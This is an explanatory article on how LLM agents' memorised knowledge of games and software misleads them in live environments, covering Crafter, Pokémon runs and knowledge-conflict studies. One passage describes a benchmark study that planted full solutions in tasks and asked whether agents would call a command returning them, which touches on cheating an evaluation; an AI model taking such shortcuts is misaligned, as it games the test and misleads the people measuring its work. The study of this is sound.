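# Prior knowledge of documented environments as a source of error in LLM agents

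## Agents, memorised knowledge and the live environment

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose actions in an environment, such as a video game, a code repository or a web shop, and gives the model the results. Many of these environments had manuals, walkthroughs, forum threads and public source code long before agents were used in them, and the model has learned from that text. An agent can therefore start a game it has never played already knowing a lot about it. This usually helps, but sometimes the live environment differs from the one described in the text, and the agent acts on facts that don't hold there. These errors are hard to spot because the facts were often true of the environment the text described.

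### Once round the loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) goes through that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the example of a user who wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README.

The model only turns text into more text. An ordinary program, the harness, gives it observations, tools and memory, and carries out its actions. (*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) uses "harness" only for the part that sets up the execution environment and scores the result, and calls the loop the "scaffold". Bolin uses "harness" more broadly, to include the loop.) Before the first step, the Codex harness assembles general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working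 directory, the user's shell, and finally the request. Together these form the context, which is all the text, and in other systems the images, that the model receives at one step.

The model replies either with a message for the user or with a request to use a tool. Here it requests a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the context. This output is an observation, the part of the environment that the agent sees. The harness then queries the model again with the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the model replies with a message for the user. The same cycle applies in a game, where the action may be a button press and the observation a screenshot or a text description.

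Long runs can exceed the context's maximum length. One remedy is compaction. An early version of Codex, for example, had the model summarise the conversation and used the summary as the new input. Another is note-taking, where the agent writes to a file outside the context and reads it back later. Anthropic reports that its model Claude, when playing Pokémon, kept tallies of training steps and maps of explored regions, and resumed from these notes after each reset. With either remedy, the model later reads text that it wrote earlier.

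### Where prior knowledge comes in

Prior knowledge is what a model learned in training and can produce without being shown it. Much of the literature calls it parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Recall means producing a claim, right or wrong, from prior knowledge. Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model, such as a manual, a wiki page or the agent's own notes.

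An agent can draw on memorised knowledge at almost any point in the loop. Suppose an agent in Crafter, an open-world survival game, observes a cow two squares to the west. The observation gives only the cow's name and position, so the agent is already relying on memory when it interprets the cow as food. It then uses that knowledge to set a goal (eat the cow) and make a prediction (the food level will rise). Prior knowledge can also bias how the agent judges the outcome. An agent sure of its prediction may assume it has dealt with its hunger without checking the status line, or blame a drop in health on a nearby zombie when the cow caused it.

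The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) models the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a true state *s*, but the agent receives only an observation *o*, a partial view that depends on the state and the action taken, and it has to maintain a belief about *s*. In the textbook version, which *Belief Memory* (2026) recounts, that belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the agent has observed. An LLM agent differs from the textbook version because it already has beliefs from training before its first observation. It also tends to lose the probabilities. *Belief Memory* argues that existing agent memory systems store uncertain inferences from partial evidence as settled conclusions.

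A model's output doesn't mark whether a claim was recalled or observed. The Codex harness tags raw tool output with its own type, but when the model writes "the cow will restore food", the sentence has no tag. It would read the same whether the model drew it from an earlier observation or from a strategy guide in its training data. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about systems that answer from retrieved documents, where the output can't show whether the document or the model's memory produced it if the two agree. Yu, Xing and colleagues compared the internal states of nine model variants with and without a passage in the context, to tell whether the model had seen the passage in training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the internal signal scored between 0.71 and 0.95, while measures based on the likelihood of the passage's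 text scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

The supposedly unseen passages behind those figures date from after February 2018, and the models came out in 2024, so some of those passages may well have been in the training data too. Yu and colleagues stress that their method detects exposure to a passage but does not establish which source a model used for an individual answer.

One could ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters respond to that question. They had each model answer from a one-sentence document or from memory, then edited its cache (the intermediate values a model stores for text it has already processed) before asking about the source. Removing or replacing the cached document never changed the model's report. Replacing the cached values for the question and answer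 with those from another run, where the wording was identical, changed the report in every eligible case. So those values contain information about where the answer came from, and the model's report depends on it. The dialogues were shorter than 300 tokens, and the experiment counted only runs in which the unedited model had given the expected answer and report. Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such reports are accurate in general.

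An agent's run is much longer than that. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six small open models, found that they attributed sources with near-perfect accuracy in single trials but showed a different pattern of errors after a delay. Plain-text summaries make attribution harder still, because when a harness replaces the history with a summary, the model processes the summary's words afresh and loses any trace of the original computation unless the summary states the source.

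### Documented environments and how they differ from the live state

A documented environment is a game or software system about which much text was already public when developers trained the model. The live state is how the environment actually is and behaves during the run. The two can come apart in five ways:

1. Another version or remake: an agent playing the original Pokémon Blue hunts for the Tea, an item that only the later remakes contain.
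2. A deliberate modification: in a rewritten Crafter, mining stone yields diamonds and cows may attack.
3. Change since training: a library has dropped a function that the training text used everywhere.
4. Local configuration: a command fails because this machine forbids writing to a folder that a standard installation leaves open.
5. Recall that was never true of any version: the agent types a command-line option that no release of the program ever had.

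*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) rewrites Crafter, changing the game's terrain, survival rules and crafting requirements so that agents cannot rely on what they already know. It adds no new objects and leaves much of common sense intact, so the world looks familiar but differs in places from what an agent expects. Of the five, local configuration is the easiest to correct because the harness can supply it directly, as Codex does with the working directory and the shell. A changed library is harder because the correct information may not have existed when training ended.

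When a model describes an environment wrongly, it is not always clear whether it is recalling another version or inventing details. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) asked twelve models to describe two games used in its experiments and told them not to invent mechanics. All eight open-weight models reported no familiarity with either game. The four commercial models all knew Cleanup, a multi-player research game, but they were plainly recalling another version, because they described the standard pixel-based game rather than the text adaptation used in the experiments. For Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, one of the four gave rules incompatible with the experiment's. It may have invented them or half-remembered a different mode of the game, and the reply alone is not enough to tell which. The probe also shows that a model may report no familiarity with an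 environment even when its documentation is public.

### Three errors that look similar

An agent that keeps walking into a wall may be following a remembered map of another version of the environment, or it may have misread the screenshot. Experimenters can rule out misread screenshots by giving the agent text instead of images. Tang and colleagues did this with a wrapper that listed the coordinates of objects, the agent's condition and its inventory. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also built the twenty invented games in *Learn2Play Bench* in text, and they note that scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual environments, depend partly on visual skill.

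Agents may not use information even when they can read it. Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions inside benchmark tasks and counted how often agents saw them and how often they acted on them. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution in 97.54% of runs, but called the command in 0.53%. Some of that gap could come from reluctance to cheat, so it may be a poor measure of inattention. However, adding a dedicated file-editing tool made agents less likely to follow up a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that agents fall back on learned habits for using the tool instead of examining the environment. If so, the failure comes from training rather than from an inability to read the information, which makes it similar to errors caused by prior knowledge.

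Agents can also make errors by reasoning badly from correct facts, and these should be ruled out before an error is attributed to prior knowledge. In Haunted Inn, one of the games of Li and colleagues, an agent learned the hidden rule for assigning guests to safe rooms but failed to plan ahead, and filled the rooms so that a later guest had nowhere safe to go. In Gemforge, where players combine ingredients into gems, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 saw one combination fail and added a rule to its own prompt against many others, including one that would have worked. The agent arrived at this false rule by overgeneralising from a true observation made during play, so cleaning up its training data would not have prevented the error.

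The remaining source of errors that can be mistaken for false memories is a wrong document in the context. When Afendulev and colleagues gave models the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo" and an instruction to prefer a relevant document over their own knowledge, the models answered "Tokyo", even though their prior knowledge was correct. Even accurate instructions can produce something that looks like a false memory. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was told to turn on a red light bulb and kept trying to focus on the bulb although there was none in the room. It expected a bulb there because it read the task description too literally, and it needed to search elsewhere.

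The first appearance of the false claim in the run is the most useful evidence of where it came from. If no earlier instruction, observation or retrieved text contains or suggests the claim, prior knowledge is the likely source. The case is much stronger if the claim matches some other version of the environment. Later appearances prove little, because the agent may be repeating the claim from its own notes.

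### What the same memory saves and costs

An agent without prior knowledge would have to learn by trial and error that doors open and that pickaxes break rock. Recalled knowledge removes most of that exploration wherever it matches the live state. But Liu and colleagues write that such priors "often fail to reflect the actual rules or dynamics" of an environment, and that an agent relying on them blindly will act wrongly.

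*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this varies by task. In one condition a language model proposed, in a single call, a model of how a small test environment works, and the agent acted on that proposal as it stood. In the other, the system refined the proposal against recorded experience and went on learning during play. The win rate rose from 8% to 83% in an environment called Lava, and only from 49% to 60% in one called Block, where the first proposal was already fairly good. "The prior proposes, the data decides", as the paper has it. (A low score for the unrefined proposal does not prove a false memory, since the model may have recalled nothing useful, or written its proposal badly.)

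Suppose an agent recalls a claim and must decide whether to check it before acting on it. The claim is right with probability *p*. Acting on it saves *s* steps if it is right and wastes *c* steps if it is wrong, and checking it takes *k* steps. Acting at once saves *ps* − (1 − *p*)*c* steps on average, and checking first saves *ps* − *k*. Checking is therefore better whenever *k* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*c*. If a claim is right 95% of the time but wastes 200 steps when wrong, a check of up to ten steps is justified. If the mistaken action deletes files or spends money that the agent cannot get back, *c* is far larger, and even a slow check is worthwhile.

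The agent seldom knows *p*, because it would have to know which of its claims rest on memory and which on what it has seen in this run. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that an agent must make this distinction to learn from its environment. Pretraining gives the agent a head start, which it must not confuse with what it has learned from interaction. The same confusion can mislead an experimenter. Li and colleagues point out that when an agent improves over repeated attempts at a familiar game, it may have learned a rule from play or merely recovered one it already had.

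## What models remember of an environment and what it is worth

An experimenter has to find out what the model remembers before separating what the agent learned in play from what it already knew. The obvious method is to ask the model.

### Quizzes and their answer keys

Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4's knowledge of Crafter, because their rewritten worlds can only mislead a model that has learned the ordinary one. They wrote 72 multiple-choice questions about the game's rules, asked GPT-4 to reason before answering, and allowed "I don't know" as a response. It got 81% right, or about 58 questions.

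The 81% doesn't measure how much text about Crafter the model absorbed, because a right answer could have come from elsewhere. Crafter imitates Minecraft, and a person who had seen neither game could guess that trees yield wood and that lava kills. The prompt described the quiz as a test of commonsense knowledge. The source of the answers doesn't matter much for Tang and colleagues' purpose, since a good guess misleads an agent in a rewritten world just as a memorised fact does.

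The answer key also has to match a version of the game. Tang and colleagues' published configuration for standard Crafter requires four stones for a furnace. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a set of six games for testing LLM agents, lists eight. A test based on the first figure would mark a model wrong for having learned the second.

Open questions are better than multiple-choice ones at showing which version of an environment a model recalls. The familiarity probe in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* used them for Cleanup. In both the standard game and the text adaptation, players collect apples, and somebody has to clean the river because pollution stops the apples from growing. But the adaptation shows every player the whole grid, and its "zap" freezes only an adjacent player, for five steps. The commercial models would have got full marks on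 a multiple-choice quiz about apples and pollution, but the quiz would not have revealed the mismatch.

A quiz on an undocumented game gives some idea of how well models can do by guessing. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared what frontier models know about official Pokémon games with what they know about two fan-made ones, about which little text exists. The models scored almost perfectly on games like Pokémon Red, but below 30% on questions about how to progress through the fan-made games. They could use general knowledge of Pokémon in both cases, so most of the gap probably comes from text about the particular game, unless the questions on the fan-made games were harder.

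All of these tests measure what a model can produce when asked, but logs of play can show what it recalls unprompted. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (July 2026), the blogger qingze had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 play Pokémon FireRed, a remake of one of the original games, from screenshots alone. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, the agent wrote in its notes that it planned to go north to Viridian City, get Oak's Parcel at the shop, and take it back to Professor Oak in exchange for a Pokédex. None of this had come up in the game yet. The agent handed over the parcel 141 turns later.

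The name "Oak's Parcel" can't have come from the screen, and it wasn't in the instructions. The agent was also playing a Chinese fan translation that showed town names in Chinese, yet it wrote the English names "Viridian" 304 times and "Pewter" 210 times in its notes and reasoning. These names are better evidence of recall than the model's remarks that it was "recalling" something, since those remarks may not describe what happened inside it.

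### Recall of the usual path

A model may reproduce the standard solution to a task yet have little knowledge of other situations that arise in it. Wu and colleagues observed this in 2023 with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one rod to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. All the models they tested could give the solution for three disks from the starting position, and some wrote out the general recursive method. But most went wrong after a few moves, once the disks were spread across all three rods. Wu and colleagues suspect that these intermediate positions rarely appear in training text.

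A memorised solution to the puzzle covers only a fraction of its legal positions. Each of *n* disks can be on any of three rods, and the rules fix the order on each rod, so there are 3ⁿ legal positions. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves and passes through 2ⁿ positions, which is 8 out of 27 for three disks and 1,024 out of 59,049 for ten. After one wrong move, the agent may be in a position that the memorised solution does not include. Even on the correct path, the second move leaves one disk on each rod, which is the kind of position that caused trouble.

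This was an informal observation, and poor planning would produce the same failures. The models are also old. GPT-4 reached 83% to 90% of the human score on the puzzle, depending on the version, while the much smaller Llama 2 13B reached 37%. The result is useful today mainly as a warning about quizzes, because a model that recites the solution perfectly may still be unable to use it when starting partway through the puzzle.

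Pokémon offers a looser parallel. qingze also ran Fable 5 with the same harness in Pokémon Crystal, an older game set in another region, Johto. The agent knew roughly that it had to head for Cherrygrove City and run an errand for a character called Mr. Pokémon. But in 763 turns, which included three attempts from the beginning, it never got past Route 29, near the start. In FireRed it had visited two towns and delivered the parcel by turn 278. qingze attributes this difference to the model remembering Johto as a list of objectives and FireRed's region, Kanto, almost as a script. That fits the logs, although Route 29 may also be harder to read from a screenshot.

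### Whether larger models remember more

Larger models probably remember more about an environment, but the direct evidence about games is thin. When qingze asked a local model with 27 billion parameters to play FireRed, it named the three starting Pokémon as Chikorita, Totodile and Treecko, which belong to two later generations of games, instead of Bulbasaur, Charmander and Squirtle. Fable 5 knew which patch of grass makes Professor Oak appear. In the Cleanup probe, the models that recognised the game were commercial ones of unpublished size, and those that didn't had at most 72 billion parameters. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of size from that of training data, and the Cleanup probe relied on what models reported about themselves.

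*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) describes a way to estimate a model's size from how well it remembers well-known texts. The method gives the model the first 4 to 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each passage and scores how often it predicts the next token correctly. Profiling one model takes about 123,000 prompts. The method can work only if accuracy rises fairly regularly with model size. That relationship may be different for obscure details of a game, such as which shop clerk holds a parcel, because they are harder to recall than a famous text.

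Larger models also can't make up for a lack of text about a game. Frontier models did well on Pokémon Red, but models of the same kind scored below 30% on the fan-made games.

Fable 5 may also know FireRed so well because of special training. Anthropic has streamed Claude playing Pokémon since early 2025, and in *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze wonders whether the company gave its model extra Pokémon material in training. qingze has no evidence for this and suggests testing it by giving the same quiz of obscure FireRed facts to models from several companies and of several sizes. Public guides could account for the near-perfect scores that Ashok and colleagues report for frontier models on official games, so special training at one company is less necessary as an explanation, though the scores don't rule it out.

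### FireRed against a game without a walkthrough

*The Brave Wanderer* reports the most direct attempt so far to measure the value of memorised walkthroughs. qingze ran Fable 5 in two games with the same harness, for 2,000 actions each. At each turn the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns the harness replaced the history with a summary the model wrote. The model had no map or access to the emulator's memory, and the game didn't pause while it was thinking.

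The first game was FireRed, and the second was Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made modification of FireRed that came out in January 2026, also in Chinese translation. In the modification, the player is a recruit in the criminal organisation that the hero of FireRed fights. qingze considers the modification essentially absent from the model's training data.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
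|---|---|---|
| Progress after 2,000 actions | First badge, middle of Route 3 | Middle of the prologue's first mission |
| Equivalent human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Share of main story (estimate) | about 10% | about 1% |
| Running time | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
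| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to notes | 68 | 66 |

The share of the main story completed exaggerates the gap because the fan-made game is far longer. Human playing time is a fairer measure, and it puts the agent 2.5 to 4.5 times as far in FireRed, for less money. Progress that takes a human an hour cost the agent about $25 to $29 in FireRed and about $113 to $170 in the fan-made game.

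The count of "blocked" also needs a correction. The harness could not record real collisions, so the count covers uses of the word in the model's own prose, and the model wrote 80% more in the second game. Per thousand output tokens, the word appeared about 0.5 times in FireRed and about 1.0 times in Team Rocket Edition, so the rate roughly doubled, while the raw count rose 3.4-fold. The agent updated its notes as often as before and was only slightly more likely to see the same frame again, so it doesn't seem to have been stuck in a loop or to have stopped keeping records.

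The agent lacked a map. At turn 456 it reached a building with a red roof and the emblem of a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team. In its reasoning it compared the building to a Pokémon Center, then walked on. At turn 1,570 a character gave it a task at the Pokémon Center on that island. The agent wrote the task down correctly, then went back to the base where it had started. Near the end, it was still guessing in its notes at which stairs might lead to the town. In FireRed, an agent could fill such gaps with remembered geography, and a reader of the results might easily mistake this for skill at navigating from pixels.

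These results come from a personal blog that reports one run of each game, and another run of either could have gone quite differently. The games also differ in difficulty. qingze notes that the warehouse maze at the start of the fan-made game is much harder than FireRed's opening town, which exaggerates the value of memory. But the second run didn't remove all relevant memory. The model still had knowledge of how Pokémon battles and menus work, and it even recalled that the same warehouse in the official game has doors with passwords. The comparison is therefore some evidence of the value of a memorised script, but very little evidence of how the agent would play with no knowledge of Pokémon. qingze proposes separating the effects of knowledge and difficulty by rearranging FireRed's map.

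### Knowing the game and playing it

Knowledge of a game is of limited use to an agent that can't carry out simple actions. Ashok and colleagues tested this separately, with 500 short tasks across ten Game Boy games, two of them official Pokémon titles. A typical task is to fish for a Pokémon or to unlock a door. The best of the models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% on average. Ignorance of a game's rules caused some failures, but the models' consistent trouble was in seeing exactly where things were on the screen, lining up with them and pressing the button in time. (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the commercial models in this test, come from their makers' cheaper ranges, so stronger models may do better.)

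Vision can't be the whole explanation, because similar failures occur in text-only games. *TextQuests* (2025) tested models on text adventures with and without the games' hints in the context. Without hints, even the best models of the time made minimal progress. Full hints helped every model, but most still failed to finish the majority of the games. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then had trouble getting back down. Larger models did much better than smaller ones from the same company, but better reasoning over a long history could explain that as easily as better memory.

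The results were similar in Crafter. GPT-4 answered 81% of the quiz correctly, but Tang and colleagues' basic GPT-4 agent earned a reward of only 7.7 in the standard game, where each of the 22 achievements is worth one point.

### Recall and supplied text

If a model doesn't remember a game, an experimenter can give it text about the game. SPRING, a 2023 system from some of the same researchers as *SmartPlay*, did this with Crafter. It extracted text from the source files of the paper that introduced the game and put it in the model's context. Wu and colleagues reuse that text as their manual for Crafter and report that it greatly improved the play of GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

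The text left out some material requirements, including the two pieces of wood needed for a crafting table. GPT-4 consistently tried to build the table with one piece, failed, and then built it with two. This is about the least harmful kind of error an agent can make, since the game rejects the action at once and the agent loses only a step or so.

Tang and colleagues got a much smaller benefit when they supplied Crafter's rules to their GPT-4 agent. In the standard game the average reward rose from 7.7 to 7.9, far less than the variation between runs. Their overall score, which gives relatively more credit for rarely achieved goals, rose from 8.0% to 11.6%. Perhaps the rules added little because the model already knew most of them. But SPRING also used GPT-4, with a different prompt and text, so the two results don't settle how much of a manual's value depends on what the model remembers.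 In a world with altered crafting requirements, supplying the standard rules lowered the reward from 5.0 to 1.8.

An agent can also write its own manual. Ashok and colleagues had an agent explore a game, picked out the stretches of play that led to unusual screens, and had a model write a guide from them. The guides improved task completion by up to 22% on some games and reduced it by 30% in the worst case.

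A guide in the context can therefore be as wrong as a memory, but it is much easier to investigate because the experimenter can read it, check which version it describes, and change one line before running the agent again. The experimenter can also remove a guide, which isn't possible with recall. qingze's instructions told the model to trust only the screen and its notes, not its memorised knowledge of Pokémon games, but the model still wrote down Oak's Parcel.

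## How a model weighs memory against what it reads and sees

When an agent's memory conflicts with what it observes, it has to decide how much weight to give each. Probability theory has an exact rule for simple cases. The rule helps to separate errors in weighing memory against observation from errors caused by lost evidence, even though a language model isn't expected to carry out the calculation.

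### The odds on a remembered claim

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation if the claim is false)

Suppose an agent remembers that a path in a game leads to a cave, and is 95% sure of it, which is odds of 19 to 1. Along the path it comes across a signpost to a harbour, then sand underfoot, then a villager who has never heard of a cave. Say that each of these is three times likelier if there is no cave. Each one then divides the odds by three, from 19 to 6.3, then 2.1, then 0.7. In probabilities, the agent's belief falls from 95% to 86%, 68% and 41%, so after the villager it should think that the cave probably isn't there. (This only works if the observations are independent of each other. Reading the same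 signpost three times counts once.)

Now suppose that the context has room for only the two latest observations. The agent always starts again from odds of 19 to 1, with only two pieces of evidence against its belief. Even if it reasons perfectly at every step, its belief never falls below 68%, however many signposts it passes, so it never learns that it was wrong. If a summary drops all the observations, the belief goes back to 95%.

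Real agents can work under similar limits. Tang and colleagues restricted their simpler agents to a window of the most recent ten steps or about 3,900 tokens. An agent that was attacked by a cow before the window began might have no record of it. Evidence can also disappear between attempts. Liu and colleagues point out that in GRPO, a common training method, only a numerical reward carries over from a failed attempt. In their own method, the model writes tips for later attempts, such as a note that it had been through the kitchen and bathroom without finding a green wire.

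A note like that preserves the evidence after the observation is gone, but a note that merely repeats the remembered claim does harm. If the agent wrote "the cave is up this path" from memory, the note has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the agent would have written it whether or not the cave existed. If the agent later mistakes the note for independent evidence that is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, it will raise its odds from 19 to 57.

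Often an agent's only evidence against its memory is that it has failed to find something, which is weak evidence. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that an item exists, and that the item, if it exists, is equally likely to be in any of 20 places. After searching ten of them and finding nothing, it should still be about 90% sure. It would have to search 19 of the 20 before the item was more likely to be absent than present. So an agent that keeps looking for the Tea in a version of Pokémon that lacks it may be weighing its evidence sensibly, and its mistake would then be that it started out too confident.

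### What models do with a contrary passage

Early measurements came from question answering, where an experimenter can create a conflict by editing a passage. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5, a language model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered Germany. On questions it had answered correctly from the original passage, the model still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on a general question set, and up to 75% after training on news questions.

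Larger models relied more on memory. On questions like those in training, among answers that matched either the memory or the passage, the share that matched the memory rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Models trained with less relevant passages later ignored passages more often, while adding edited passages to the training data nearly eliminated this behavior. How much a model relies on a passage therefore depends at least partly on how useful passages were in its training.

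Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the edited passages were simply unconvincing. Swapping names produces sentences like "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington after being shown one such sentence. So they asked each model a question, had it write down the background it remembered, and then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. The model had to choose between the two answers or say that it was uncertain.

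When GPT-4 saw only passages that contradicted its remembered answer, it kept that answer in just 8.9% of the cases where it chose either its own answer or the passages' answer. With one passage supporting each answer, the figure was 65.4%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which seems too harsh, because two equally good opposing passages cancel out and an ideal reasoner would keep its original answer.

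More worryingly, GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time when it read two contrary passages, but 50.3% of the time when it also read one supporting passage. The added passage restated what the model had already recalled, so by the odds rule it should have changed very little. GPT-4 may have had no way to identify the passage's source, but an agent that reads its own notes is in the same position.

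The order of the passages also affected some models, even though multiplying the same ratios in a different order gives the same result. Google's PaLM 2 kept its remembered answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% of the time when the contrary passage did. The order made almost no difference for GPT-4.

Both studies mostly measured how far models stick to memory, not whether they were right to. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated two possible errors: keeping a wrong answer from memory when the passage is correct, and adopting a wrong answer from the passage when memory is correct. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, and recorded how six models answered without a passage. They then supplied passages with either the correct answer or one of several wrong ones, ranging from slightly off to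 absurd.

| Model | Followed a wrong passage when its memory was right | Kept a wrong memory when the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Whether these models rely too heavily on passages depends on how often the passages are wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou planted many more errors than a normal collection of documents would contain. GPT-4o got 46.7% of the questions right without a passage and 94.1% with a correct one. If most passages in ordinary use are correct, a model that nearly always follows them will do well and make most of its mistakes on the few that are wrong.

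Under the odds rule, a model should follow a passage less often when it is more confident in its own answer, and the results matched this. For every extra ten percentage points of probability a model gave its own answer, the rate at which it followed the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. But the models were often overconfident. On questions about names, GPT-4o gave its unaided answers an average probability of 84.7%, though 44.5% of them were right. Llama 3 averaged 73.2% over all subjects and was right 22.8% of the time. (These probabilities are averaged over the tokens in an answer, so they only roughly measure confidence in the whole answer.) An agent this overconfident will need a lot of contrary evidence to change its answer.

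Whether models accepted a passage also depended on how plausible it was. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted passages that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. It could therefore reject absurd doses, but it accepted 45 mg, which was wrong but plausible. A manual for a neighbouring version of a program or game is likely to contain plausible errors of this kind.

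A model may be less likely to follow a passage when other text surrounds it. When Wu, Wu and Zou added four similar documents, GPT-4o followed a wrong passage over a correct memory 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% with one document. That is an improvement, but the added documents also made Claude Opus less likely to follow a correct passage over a wrong memory, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

A model can wrongly trust a passage or wrongly stick to its memory, and it is hard to reduce one error without increasing the other. Wu, Wu and Zou compared a model's confidence in its answers with and without the passage, and kept the answer whose confidence ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate of wrongly sticking to memory, which had been low, roughly quadrupled.

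The right balance also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) links how models respond to these conflicts to the knowledge the task requires. For example, a model needs its own knowledge to check a passage for mistakes, but should leave it out when summarising the passage. An agent often switches between such tasks. The models with figures above are all now old, and current ones may strike a different balance, so the percentages are better evidence of what influences a model than of how often a current agent will go wrong.

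### Recall and copying inside the network

Researchers can follow some of this competition inside small models. These models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for each position in the text and add to it at every layer. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. The model converts the final list at the last position into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the word with the highest score is the most likely to come next. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can isolate one head's contribution and see which words' scores it raises.

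Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, did this with GPT-2 small, a model of 117 million parameters. They used 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", all about facts that the model completed correctly when left alone. The process went roughly as follows:

1. In the early layers, information about "Apple" builds up at the position of the word "iPhone". Information about "Google" is strongest at the position of "Google" itself.
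2. In the later layers, mostly after the fifth of twelve, attention heads bring both to the last position, and both scores rise.
3. Several heads strongly favour "Google", which they copy from the first sentence. Two heads near the end work against them. These two heads also attend to "Google", but they lower its score.
4. "Google" comes out ahead of "Apple" in 96% of the prompts.

The remembered answer gets most of its help from heads that suppress its rival, "Google", rather than raise the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues switched off both heads, the remembered answer won in 0.65% of prompts instead of about 4%. When they multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the remembered answer won in 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B, a much larger model, raised the figure from 30% to 50%.

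Since the prompt begins with "Redefine", "Google" is arguably the right answer, and the intervention made the models worse at the task. The intervention shows that these heads affect the outcome, but it doesn't make the models any better at judging which source to trust.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had earlier pushed a model the other way. They told it that the capital of Poland was London, then asked for the capital of Poland, and repeated this for every pairing of 248 countries and capitals. The training data of their main models, the Pythia series, is public, so they could count how often each name occurred in it. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave the remembered capital. This is relevant to documented environments, because a famous game is likely to produce memories that are harder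 to overrule than those of an obscure one. (That is an extrapolation from capital cities.)

They then searched the 384 attention heads of Pythia 1.4B for one that promoted the remembered capital. Multiplying that head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect rather than just removing it. Strengthening the head was much less effective, raising remembered answers only to 50%.

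When Yu, Merullo and Pavlick applied the same settings to facts about products, dates and names, the model gave fewer answers from either memory or the prompt, and more invalid ones. The head turned out to promote geographical words rather than remembered answers in general, which explains at least part of its apparent preference for memory.

Later work makes it look even less likely that a single control sets how much a model relies on memory over context. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as a sum of contributions from several mechanisms. Some attention heads respond to the subject of a question, some to the relation being asked about, and some to both. Subject heads can supply facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the question. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results of Ortu and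 colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia, but found that heads were much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

These interventions establish cause and effect, since changing a few numbers changes the answer. But they were tested on short prompts with one-word or one-city answers, in models far smaller than those that run agents. An agent may face a conflict between a remembered route and forty screenshots, and these results don't show that the same few heads determine which one it follows.

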